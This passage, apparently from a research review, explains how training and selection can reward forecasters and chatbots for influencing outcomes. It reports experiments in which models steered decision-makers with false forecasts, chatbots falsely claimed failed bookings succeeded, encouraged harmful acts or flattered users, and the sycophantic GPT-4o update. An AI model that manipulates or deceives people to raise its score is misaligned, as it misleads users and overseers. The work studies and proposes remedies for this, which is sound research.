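Another approach is to estimate the score each possible forecast would earn, called its value, and publish the forecast with the highest value. Treutlein and Hudson point out that both this method and policy gradients aim at the performatively optimal forecast, because the scores they learn from include the forecast's influence. In Example 2, a value-learner that tried the whole range would therefore publish 0.95. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, a method of this kind, learned to exploit its influence in some of their tests.

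The reward for influence may be hard to detect among random outcomes. In Example 1, the gap of 0.04 between the two average losses exceeds twice its standard error only after roughly 400 banks have received each forecast. In Example 2, the losses for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 differ by about 0.20, so a handful of banks would be enough. A method that rewards influence in principle may therefore take a long time to produce exploitation when the influence is weak.

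Reinforcement learning can also avoid rewarding influence. Treutlein and Hudson mention "decoupled approval", which samples the action a model takes independently of the action a supervisor grades, so the graded action cannot affect its own grade.

### Estimating influence on purpose

Sometimes developers want a model to take its influence into account. A shop should consider that higher prices reduce demand, for example. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, designed an algorithm for such cases, called performative gradient descent. The developers

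1. deploy a few models in turn, using ordinary gradient updates, and record the data that follow each one;
2. compare the changes in the data with the changes in the model to estimate how strongly the data react;
3. add the resulting influence term to the ordinary gradient, deploy the updated model, and return to step 2.

In Example 1, two rounds of retraining data are enough to estimate the slope of the outcome map. When the forecast fell from 0.9 to 0.65, the failure rate fell from 0.65 to 0.525, so the slope is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. With real data, the developers would also need to know the general form of the distribution, such as a bell curve whose mean depends on the model.

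Izzo and colleagues tested performative gradient descent on simulated data. In one test, a seller set prices for five goods, and demand for each fell steadily as its price rose. Repeated risk minimisation treated demand as fixed, so it kept every price at the permitted maximum. Performative gradient descent found prices that brought in more revenue than either form of retraining. In a regression test, where the model's parameter changed the relationship it was estimating, the algorithm's loss was less than a tenth of the loss from retraining. The gain was smaller, about 9%, for a spam filter facing spammers who adapted to it.

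All the information about how customers react is in the training code. The trained "model" in the pricing test is a list of five prices, and nobody could tell from it that the algorithm had estimated demand. Any competent seller takes demand into account, but the same correction applied to the forecaster in Example 1 leads to a false forecast of 0.

### Manipulating a decision-maker

Hudson studied the effects of using this kind of gradient to train a neural network that advises a decision-maker. The network gives conditional forecasts, which state how likely each outcome would be under each action the decision-maker could take. These forecasts can influence which action the decision-maker chooses, even though each one already takes a particular action as given.

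For the intensive-care patients, the risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If a forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead claims that 95% would die with the care, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected squared error on its accurate 90% forecast is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false forecast is never scored because no patient gets the care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem when there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

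Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score them against each other. In zero-sum scoring, a forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals on the same event. If the hospital withholds the care and both forecasters said 90%, each gets a relative score of zero, however predictable the deaths are. Neither forecaster therefore gains by steering the hospital towards predictable outcomes.

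Lying can also leave a forecaster with a larger loss than its rival. Suppose the hospital follows the more favourable forecast for each action, and the rival honestly reports a 20% risk with care. The hospital gives the care, and the forecaster that said 95% has an expected loss of 0.72, compared with its rival's 0.16. Hudson proves that the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium if the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this.

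The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probability of each outcome, given the context and the action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that looked better under the forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models on a logarithmic loss and propagated the gradient through the decision-maker's choice, so each update accounted for how changing a forecast would change the action.

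The first experiment compared three training set-ups:

- no intervention;
- an "exact" zero-sum objective, in which the model competes with a frozen copy that makes identical forecasts;
- a zero-sum objective with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, so that one model produces two slightly different forecasts that compete.

Hudson measured accuracy both with the decision-maker's choice taken into account and with all eight actions weighted equally. Without an intervention, the model gained most on the first measure, because it steered the decision-maker towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Its accuracy on the second measure rose, then fell sharply. The decision-maker's utility stopped rising around when the two measures diverged. Under both zero-sum objectives, the two measures and the decision-maker's utility kept improving.

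Without an intervention, manipulation reinforced itself during training. When the forecast for an action was poor, the gradient pushed the model to ensure that the decision-maker avoided that action. It also discouraged corrections to the forecast that would make the action more attractive. An early error could therefore persist because the decision-maker avoided the action on which the forecast would have been scored.

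The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two zero-sum objectives with a simpler remedy, which removed the part of the gradient that ran through the decision-maker's choice. The exact zero-sum objective performed much like the simpler remedy because the two produce almost the same gradients. The dropout version removed the manipulation fastest, ended with more accurate forecasts and gave the decision-maker higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the simpler remedy but not over the exact version.

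It is uncertain why dropout helped. Hudson speculates that when two forecasts about an action differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker takes that action, which can free a model stuck on a false forecast. In an earlier preprint, Hudson suggested that training with dropout led the decision-maker to try more of the actions.

These experiments show that an ordinary network becomes manipulative when its gradient updates include a term for the influence of its forecasts, even with no search over forecasts built into the network. Hudson added that term by hand, as the simplest way to produce manipulation in an artificial world, so the experiments do not show that exploitation arises unprompted. They also provide little evidence about how often developers would include the term by accident.

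### Removing the reward for influence

Zero-sum scoring also works on the invented bank. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities p and r, and the newspaper publishes their average. The slope of the first forecaster's expected loss, relative to its rival's, is

2(p − f) − 2s(p − r),

where f is the true probability after publication and s is the effect on f of a small change in p. When the forecasters agree, the second term vanishes and only the ordinary slope is left. In Example 1 they settle at 0.40. The influence term returns if they disagree, since each would then gain from moving the event towards its own side of the argument.

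The developers could change the scoring rule instead. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rules make the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. One rule that works in Example 1 gives a score of e^(kp)(1 + k(y − p)), where p is the forecast probability that the bank fails and y is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is then 0.40 + 1/k, so k = 100 gives 0.41, compared with 0 under squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee is possible for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

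### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Chatbots give clearer evidence that reinforcement learning can reward influence even when no one writes it into the gradient. A chatbot's reply influences whether the user gives it a thumbs-up. Training that makes highly rated replies more common therefore rewards both replies that help users and replies that only make users feel helped.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of the replies that users liked and fewer of those they disliked. The chatbot behaved almost entirely well at the start, but within a few rounds it had learned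 harmful ways to win approval:

- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if those users rewarded encouragement.
- It agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme.
- It left out the risks of harmful actions that users were considering, because those who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings.

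The last case is the closest to a performative forecast, because the chatbot changed what the user did and gained from the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic. They wrote the rules for how users would react, so the experiment tests whether training finds a reward for manipulation when one is available, but it cannot establish how often real users reward manipulation.

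In the therapy conversations, the chatbot also learned to manipulate only the users who rewarded harmful replies, even when they made up just 2% of users, and it behaved properly with the rest. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

The usual remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying but left it with the subtler habit of nudging users away from booking at all.

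The chatbot did not need to plan far ahead, because conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers suspect that training distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned a reward. So we know that the training method produced the manipulation, but not whether the chatbot represents its effect on users.

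Companies have since used this kind of feedback from real users. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether a reply will receive a "Love" reaction and trains the chatbot partly on that prediction. "Love" reactions rose by 28% in live tests. That figure alone does not show whether the replies became better or more ingratiating.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have contributed, along with other changes. It also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode is weaker evidence about cause than the simulations, but it involved real users.

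Later experiments extended the result beyond thumbs-up ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive tasks, including sales and social media, and found that small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise found that misaligned behaviour emerged without instruction when reinforcement learning rewarded persuasion alone, and that safeguards reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about remedies, reporting that training models to avoid manipulative outputs has mostly had mixed success and can reward deception that is harder to detect.

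### How developers train language-model forecasters

Language models that forecast real events are closer to the invented banks, and many of them are trained by reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward. Whether this training rewards influence depends first on whether the events are still undecided.

Most published training methods use questions that have already been resolved. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) trained models on 9,800 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved by December 2024. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let the model search the web, filtering out anything published after each question's cutoff date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) built its questions from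 fixed monthly snapshots of the news. A forecast made in training cannot change an event that is already over, so reinforcement learning on these questions does not reward influencing it, though this does not settle how the model will behave once people read its forecasts.

Such training can still push forecasts towards 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues generated two forecasts for each question and trained the model to prefer whichever came closer to the outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.9 beats an honest 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. One of their trained models made more forecasts that were very close to the outcome (33% of questions, up from 23%) and slightly more that were badly wrong (8.5%, up from 7.5%). Overconfident forecasts are therefore poor evidence of exploitation unless researchers have ruled out the training signal as the cause.

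*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions. Each evening the system poses about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening the system looks up the outcomes, computes the squared errors and updates the model. The forecasts could in principle influence the outcomes, because the events are still open when the model makes them. But the researchers don't describe publishing the forecasts, and a forecast that nobody reads can't change how people behave. Many of the outcomes, like the temperature in Dallas, would also be hard to influence.

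Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, also train on open questions, but their reward does not depend on the outcome. Another language model grades the quality of the search, the evidence and the reasoning. Any incentive for manipulation therefore shifts from the event to the grader, since the forecaster would earn more by impressing the grader but nothing by changing the event. The researchers give the lowest reward to work that contains invented facts.

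Even if developers did publish live forecasts, a common feature of their training methods could remove most of the reward for influence. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several forecasts for the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average. Han and colleagues generate four per question and score them all against one outcome, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) does the same with a logarithmic score. With four forecasts, a score minus the group average equals three quarters of Hudson's zero-sum score, which is the forecast's score minus the average of the other three.

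Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that subtracting the group average shrinks the expected update but does not change its direction. Their proof assumes that the forecasts do not affect the outcome, which is safe for the resolved questions they train on. If the forecasts did affect a shared outcome, the subtraction would change the direction too, because making the event more predictable would improve every score in the group, and subtracting the average would largely cancel that gain.

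The cancellation depends on all four forecasts sharing one outcome. Suppose a developer in Example 1 instead sent each forecast to the depositors of a different bank and scored it against what happened to that bank. The comparison within the group would then include each forecast's consequences, and training would again favour a forecast of 0.

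## Selection among many training runs

An outer loop that compares whole training runs rewards influence only if each run's forecasts have their own consequences, just as comparing forecasts within a group rewards influence only if each forecast has its own consequences. A stop-gradient inside each run doesn't prevent the outer loop from rewarding influence, because the run's score still depends on how depositors reacted to its forecasts.

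### Twenty forecasters for Example 2

Suppose a developer trains 20 forecasters on banks like the one in Example 2, where the chance of failure is 0.5 if the forecast is below 0.7 and 0.95 otherwise. Each run has its own bank, whose depositors read only that run's forecasts, and its initial forecast is a random number between 0 and 1. Assume each run is scored by its expected loss, so that chance outcomes don't affect the ranking.

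Ordinary retraining moves a run's forecast to 0.5 if it starts below 0.7, and to 0.95 otherwise. On average, 6 of the 20 runs end up at 0.95. The developer then replaces the worst fifth of the runs with copies of the best fifth, trains all the runs a little longer, and repeats the replacement.

| Exchanges so far | Runs at 0.5 | Runs at 0.95 | Average expected loss | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
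| 0 | 14 | 6 | 0.189 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.149 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 0.108 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 0.068 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

Retraining then keeps all 20 runs at 0.95, because that forecast is accurate once published. The random starts put six runs at 0.95, and copying spread their forecast to the rest. No update moved a forecast towards 0.95 in response to the lower loss there.

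The number of runs matters because selection can only copy what some run already does. The chance that no run starts at 0.7 or higher is less than one in a thousand with 20 runs, but 17% with five. If none of the five does, the developer has only forecasters at 0.5 to copy.

Selection also requires each run's forecast to affect that run's own score. Suppose a newspaper instead publishes the average of the 20 settled forecasts, all about a single bank. The average, 0.635, is below the threshold, so the bank fails with probability 0.5. The runs at 0.95 now have an expected loss of 0.45, against 0.25 for the others, and the developer would discard them within two exchanges. If the average had been above 0.7, the runs at 0.95 would have scored better, but only because they matched an outcome that all 20 runs shared.

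### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, made this kind of copying into a general training method. They wanted to find good hyperparameters, which are settings that ordinary training leaves alone, such as the learning rate (the size of each update). Developers who use the method

1. train every model separately with ordinary updates for a set number of steps, called the interval;
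2. score every model;
3. overwrite the worst fifth with copies of models from the best fifth, including both their weights and their hyperparameters;
4. change the hyperparameters slightly at random, for instance by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and return to training.

The updates in step 1 are the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the score in step 2 can differ from the quantity that the updates improve. An outer loop can therefore select for any trait that raises the score, including traits that the inner loop tends to reduce.

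Whether a model can raise its score by influencing its surroundings depends on how the developers measure the score. Jaderberg and colleagues scored their game-playing agents on the last ten episodes of training, in which the agents' own moves affected what happened next. They scored translation models on a fixed set of sentences, which no translation could alter. They also observed that when an agent made a lucky discovery while exploring a game, copying soon spread it to the whole population. If an agent happened to find a way to raise its score by influencing its surroundings, that behavior would spread in the same way.

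### A prediction test with a hidden reward

Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training can make a learner exploit influence that its own updates don't account for. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier version of the work by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, appeared at a machine-learning safety workshop. The tests are deliberately tiny, so that any learner that training rewarded for influence should easily learn to exploit it. A large model might fail to do so only because it hadn't worked out how.

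In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of zero. The second always has variance 1. The first has variance σ² unless the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero.

The best prediction for the present step is zero for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds just over 0.25 to its expected squared error, but makes the first number perfectly predictable one step later. A learner that always predicts zero has a total expected loss of 1 + σ² per step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has a loss of just over 1.25. The manipulation therefore lowers the total loss whenever σ² is above 0.25, and in that case, as in Example 1, the forecast that scores best over time is false.

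Ordinary gradient descent does not favor that forecast, because each update uses only the present step's loss, and the benefit arrives one step later. Krueger and colleagues found that it almost never produced the forecast. They then added population-based training, an outer loop meant only to tune the learning rate, and left the task, the loss and the inner loop's updates unchanged. With a large population, the learners often held their second prediction above 0.5.

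### A game against one's own past

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. In the standard game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
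| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always costs ½ now and always adds 1 to the next reward. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability c at every step. It gets 1 for each previous cooperation, pays ½ for each present one, and pays another ½ regardless, so its average reward is

c − c/2 − ½ = (c − 1)/2.

A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½.

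Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and made it myopic, meaning that it optimised only the present reward. A myopic update treats the previous move as fixed, so only the penalty −c/2 depends on c. Its slope is −½, which pushes the learner towards defection. The average reward has a slope of +½ because it also includes the 1 that cooperating adds to the next reward. The myopic update leaves out this 1, just as an ordinary forecasting update leaves out the influence term.

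A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation here stands for any behaviour that sacrifices present score to make the learner's future data more favourable, such as driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The myopic learners almost always defected when trained without an outer loop, but they often cooperated under population-based training.

Failures became more common in both tests as the population grew and as the interval got shorter. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the game, and found that cooperation required both a large enough population and a short enough interval. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner that the outer loop can copy. With a short interval, the outer loop has more chances to copy it, and the myopic updates have less time to push the copies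 back towards defection.

In Example 1, retraining would keep moving a low forecast back towards 0.40, so an outer loop would have to act often or slow the retraining to keep the forecast low. Example 2 has no such conflict, because 0.95 is a fixed point and retraining doesn't move the forecast away from it.

### Two ways an outer loop can reward influence

The outer loop's longer horizon can't fully explain why the learner cooperates. When the interval is many steps long, the benefits of early cooperation have time to arrive before the outer loop scores the learner. But Krueger and colleagues also saw cooperation when the interval was a single step and the score was a single reward.

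They proposed that population-based training also exploits a correlation between a learner's policy and the state it finds itself in. A learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated at the last step too, so its present reward is likely to include the bonus. Across a population of learners with different, steady values of c, the expected reward per step is (c − 1)/2, which is highest for the most cooperative. The gradient update measures what a learner would gain by acting differently now. The outer loop instead compares learners whose earlier moves have already affected their present rewards, so it favors cooperators.

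Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, an interval of one step and no inner loop. All five cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step the original defector earns −½, because it is defecting after a defection, while its copy earns ½. The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy, and in their account the cycle repeats. But if one carries the example forward using the reward table, both defectors earn −½ at the following step while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to overwrite the defectors with cooperators. Two steps later all five are cooperators again.

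To test the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms with one property but not the other. To test the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of the rewards over the interval. The learners behaved non-myopically, but only when the interval was longer than one step. This fits the explanation, because a one-step sum leaves out an action's later effects. It also shows that the effect doesn't depend on population-based training's copying rule.

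To study the correlation, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. The learner keeps an average of the immediate rewards that followed each action. It takes the action with the higher average, except on a tenth of the steps, when it acts at random. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its last action mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −½, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. Its average for cooperation can then be at least as high as its average for defection.

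In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its value estimates for cooperation and defection stayed close together in those runs. Whenever the estimate for defection was higher, the learner defected several times in a row, earned −½ for it, and so lowered that estimate again. In the other two runs, the estimate for cooperation fell and the learner defected.

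This happened only under favourable starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½, and started the game as if its previous move had been cooperation. Otherwise the learners always ended up defecting. In a set of 30 runs that included the first five, the learner learned to cooperate most of the time in 10. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the experiment from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they have no proof that it would last for ever. The result shows that a supposedly myopic method can reward influence because it treats a correlation as an effect, but provides little evidence of how often that would happen if researchers didn't arrange the starting conditions.

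Each learner in the game consisted of a single adjustable number or, for Q-learning, a pair of averages, so it could not represent the game's rules or plan to benefit from them. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that selection alone can produce a learner that exploits its influence without representing it.

### Selecting news recommenders for accuracy

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site to test whether the effect would appear in something closer to a real product. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site samples from those predictions to choose the top article. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in similar ones. How often users of that type come back also changes, depending on how much the article interested them.

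The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the weights of the least accurate recommenders with those of the most accurate, leaving hyperparameters unchanged. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

The recommenders became accurate sooner with the outer loop. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

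Some of that shift could be a side effect of greater accuracy. A recommender that predicts clicks well shows people what they already like, and in this simulation that alone strengthens their interests and brings them back. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more shift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers interpret this as a sign that only fairly strong performers respond to the incentive. The comparison makes it less likely that the extra shift is just a side effect of accuracy, but it doesn't show which part of that shift the outer loop selected.

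As Krueger and colleagues stress, they built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment tests only whether selection increases it. The results held as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and the mix changed faster than individual interests did. The researchers suggest that if interests change too fast, recommenders must keep relearning the task, so the outer loop gains little from influencing users.

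### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners on N copies of an environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's evaluations, no learner returns to the same copy before it is scored. When a learner improves its copy, the benefit therefore goes to the next learner there.

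The formula for the game shows why this should work. Let c be one learner's probability of cooperating and m the average across the population. With swapping, the previous move in the learner's current environment was somebody else's, so its expected reward is

m − c/2 − ½.

The bonus now depends on m, which is nearly the same for every learner. The main difference between learners is the c/2 that cooperators lose, so the outer loop selects for defection, as the myopic updates do.

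In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and Q-learning with context swapping never settled on cooperation. Context swapping worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. This may be because frequent copying soon fills a small population with near-identical learners, so a cooperator often inherits an environment from its own copy and still collects the bonus, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

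On the simulated news site, Krueger and colleagues found that the remedy had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shift under population-based training, and that it made learning harder for recommenders without an outer loop. The remedy relies on the environments being interchangeable. The 20 copies of the site start out the same, but they drift apart as the recommenders influence their users, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience was repeatedly moved to another.

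Moving the learner would fail for a different reason on the invented banks. In the game, a learner cooperates at one step and benefits at the next, so it can be moved in between. In Example 2, the forecast of 0.95 frightens the depositors of the same bank on which the forecaster is about to be graded, so moving the forecaster to a new bank afterwards is too late to separate it from the gain. Making the forecaster myopic would also fail, because the benefit comes in the present step. Grading all the runs on a shared outcome, or on banks whose depositors never saw the runs' forecasts, would work.

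### Population-based training of language models

Population-based training has succeeded in games, including StarCraft II, but developers have seldom applied it to language models. Those who do usually want better performance and aren't looking for exploitation. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a small model at once on puzzles, mathematics, programming and simulated office tasks. The population outperformed eight independent runs using the same amount of computing, and it recovered from poor initial settings that ruined the independent runs.

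Xu and colleagues use an outer loop that copies models less often than the original does. It leaves the best three quarters of the models alone. It changes only the settings of a weaker model, unless that model has fallen far behind the leader, in which case it replaces the model with a copy of a better one. They did this because scores on small validation sets are noisy and frequent copying makes the population too uniform. Less copying should also weaken selection for any trait, including influence.

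The scores come from a fixed set of validation tasks that the models never train on. A model's answer to one puzzle doesn't change the next, and the model has no audience whose later behaviour could raise its score. The influence that Krueger and colleagues studied can therefore hardly affect the ranking. The same algorithm could favour such influence if a developer replaced the validation set with ratings from live users.

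In other outer loops, language models do the selecting. *LLMZero* (2026) describes agents that search for good reinforcement learning training strategies by trying one change at a time, and suggests combining this search with a population of models as a next step. An agent that reads the results before proposing the next change can probably find high-scoring strategies in fewer trials than random variation would. If influence contributes to those scores, the agent could also find influential strategies sooner.

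### Hyperparameter search and the choice of checkpoints

Most developers run simpler outer loops than these. They try several learning rates, save versions of a model during training and keep one, or test two versions on the public. Whether these choices favour influence again depends on what the developers measure and on what they keep.

An ordinary hyperparameter search passes on only settings. Krueger and colleagues consider population-based training a stronger kind of selection because it also copies the trained weights, and does so many times in each run. Even so, selecting settings alone can favor a forecast that lowers its own loss by influencing the outcome. Suppose two runs of Example 1 both start with a forecast of 0, and each update closes a fixed share of the distance to 0.40. That share is the learning rate. After ten updates, a run with a learning rate of 0.5 forecasts almost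 exactly 0.40 and has an expected loss of 0.24. A run with a learning rate of 0.01 has only reached 0.04 and has an expected loss of 0.204. A developer who compared live losses would prefer the second run, even though it had learned less, because its overly optimistic forecast kept depositors calm.

That advantage depends on the starting point. If both runs had started at 0.9, the search would have selected the faster one. A search like this selects for influence where the available settings happen to preserve it, but it cannot move a forecast directly towards the best one.

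Choosing among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, does carry weights forward. When retraining in Example 1 starts at 0, the expected loss rises at every stage, so a developer who redeployed the checkpoint with the lowest live loss would choose the first, which forecasts 0. Each training update ignored the forecast's influence on the outcome, but this choice would take it into account because live loss reflects that influence. If the developer instead compared the checkpoints on old banks whose outcomes were already settled, the forecast's influence would not affect the choice.

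### Live tests and the sycophantic GPT-4o

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. It comes closest to the calculation with 20 banks, because each version is scored on the people it has affected. Suppose a developer in Example 2 sent a forecast of 0.5 to depositors at some banks and 0.95 to depositors at others. The second version would score much better, without any statistical error in the test.

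OpenAI used a selection process of this kind for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the process from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different training recipes, picked a handful by their scores on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some ChatGPT users. A version known internally as HH did best, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

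A team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought that HH was too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had no specific launch test for sycophancy, that its other evaluations looked good, and that positive signals from users decided the release. At the last stage, then, selection by users' reactions overrode the only check that had detected the problem.

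Selection probably didn't create the sycophancy, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the engineers who investigated HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI wrote that the reward from users' ratings and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. On both accounts, the training reward had already produced the behaviour before the live test, which then favoured it or at least failed to stop it. Neither OpenAI nor the two reporters published figures on how sycophantic the rejected finalists were, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the final choice added to the sycophancy.

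Earlier rounds of selection may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines those that look beneficial, and it suspects that several changes that had each looked good alone made the model sycophantic when combined. Sam Altman, the chief executive, included the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Each update may reuse mainly the previous one's training recipe rather than its weights, since OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model. In that respect the process looks more like a hyperparameter search than like population-based training.

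The episode is even weaker evidence that the model scored well by changing its users. People may have liked flattery all along, in which case HH satisfied an existing taste, much as an accurate forecaster predicts an event without affecting it. Higher daily use is ambiguous too, because people return both to products they enjoy and to products that have made them dependent. A better test would recruit people who had never used HH, randomly assign some of them to use it for several weeks, and then show everyone the same flattering replies. If the HH users gave higher ratings, HH would have changed what they wanted, and a score that rose for that reason would be performative exploitation. Even that result would leave open whether GPT-4o represented its effect on users, since the one-number learners in the game exploited their influence without representing anything.

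### Competition between companies

Markets can act as a further outer loop, because products that keep their users survive and rivals imitate them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer new version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is evidence that competition affects what a developer measures and aims for, but it doesn't establish that the market has favoured models that change their users over models that merely suit them.

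Competition also selects imprecisely, because companies can see that a rival's chatbot is popular but can't copy its weights, and they may imitate the wrong feature. Competition should favour influence most where each product mainly affects its own customers, as a companion chatbot does. By contrast, if one company's published forecasts of the national economy made growth steadier and easier to predict, every competing forecaster would score better too, and customers comparing their records would have no reason to prefer the one that had caused the change.

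## A trained model that knows its influence and uses it

Retraining, direct reward and selection can each lead even a model that consists of a single stored number to make self-fulfilling or exploitative forecasts. A model that pursues influence has to be more complex, because it works out the effects of its forecast separately for each question.

### From a picture of the world to a forecast

Such a model

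1. has a picture of the world that includes its own forecast and the people who will read it;
2. considers several forecasts that it could publish;
3. predicts what would happen after each one;
4. publishes the forecast whose consequences best serve its aim.

A model can know about its influence without using it this way. In Example 1, three forecasters with the same knowledge of the bank's finances could publish three different numbers.

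| Forecaster | How it treats its influence | Forecast | True chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | Ignores it | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Honest | Represents it and reports what it then believes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score-pursuing | Represents it and picks the best-scoring forecast | 0 | 0.20 |

The consequence-blind model forecasts as if no one would read its answer. The honest model accounts for the depositors' reaction and publishes the number that will be right once they have read it, although this gives it the highest expected loss of the three. The score-pursuing model may have the same information as the honest one and differ only in how it chooses a forecast.

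A model may also use its influence for an aim other than accuracy. If it aimed to keep the bank in Example 1 open, it would publish 0, as the score-pursuing model does. In Example 2 the two aims conflict, because the score-pursuing model would publish 0.95, but protecting the bank requires a number below 0.7.

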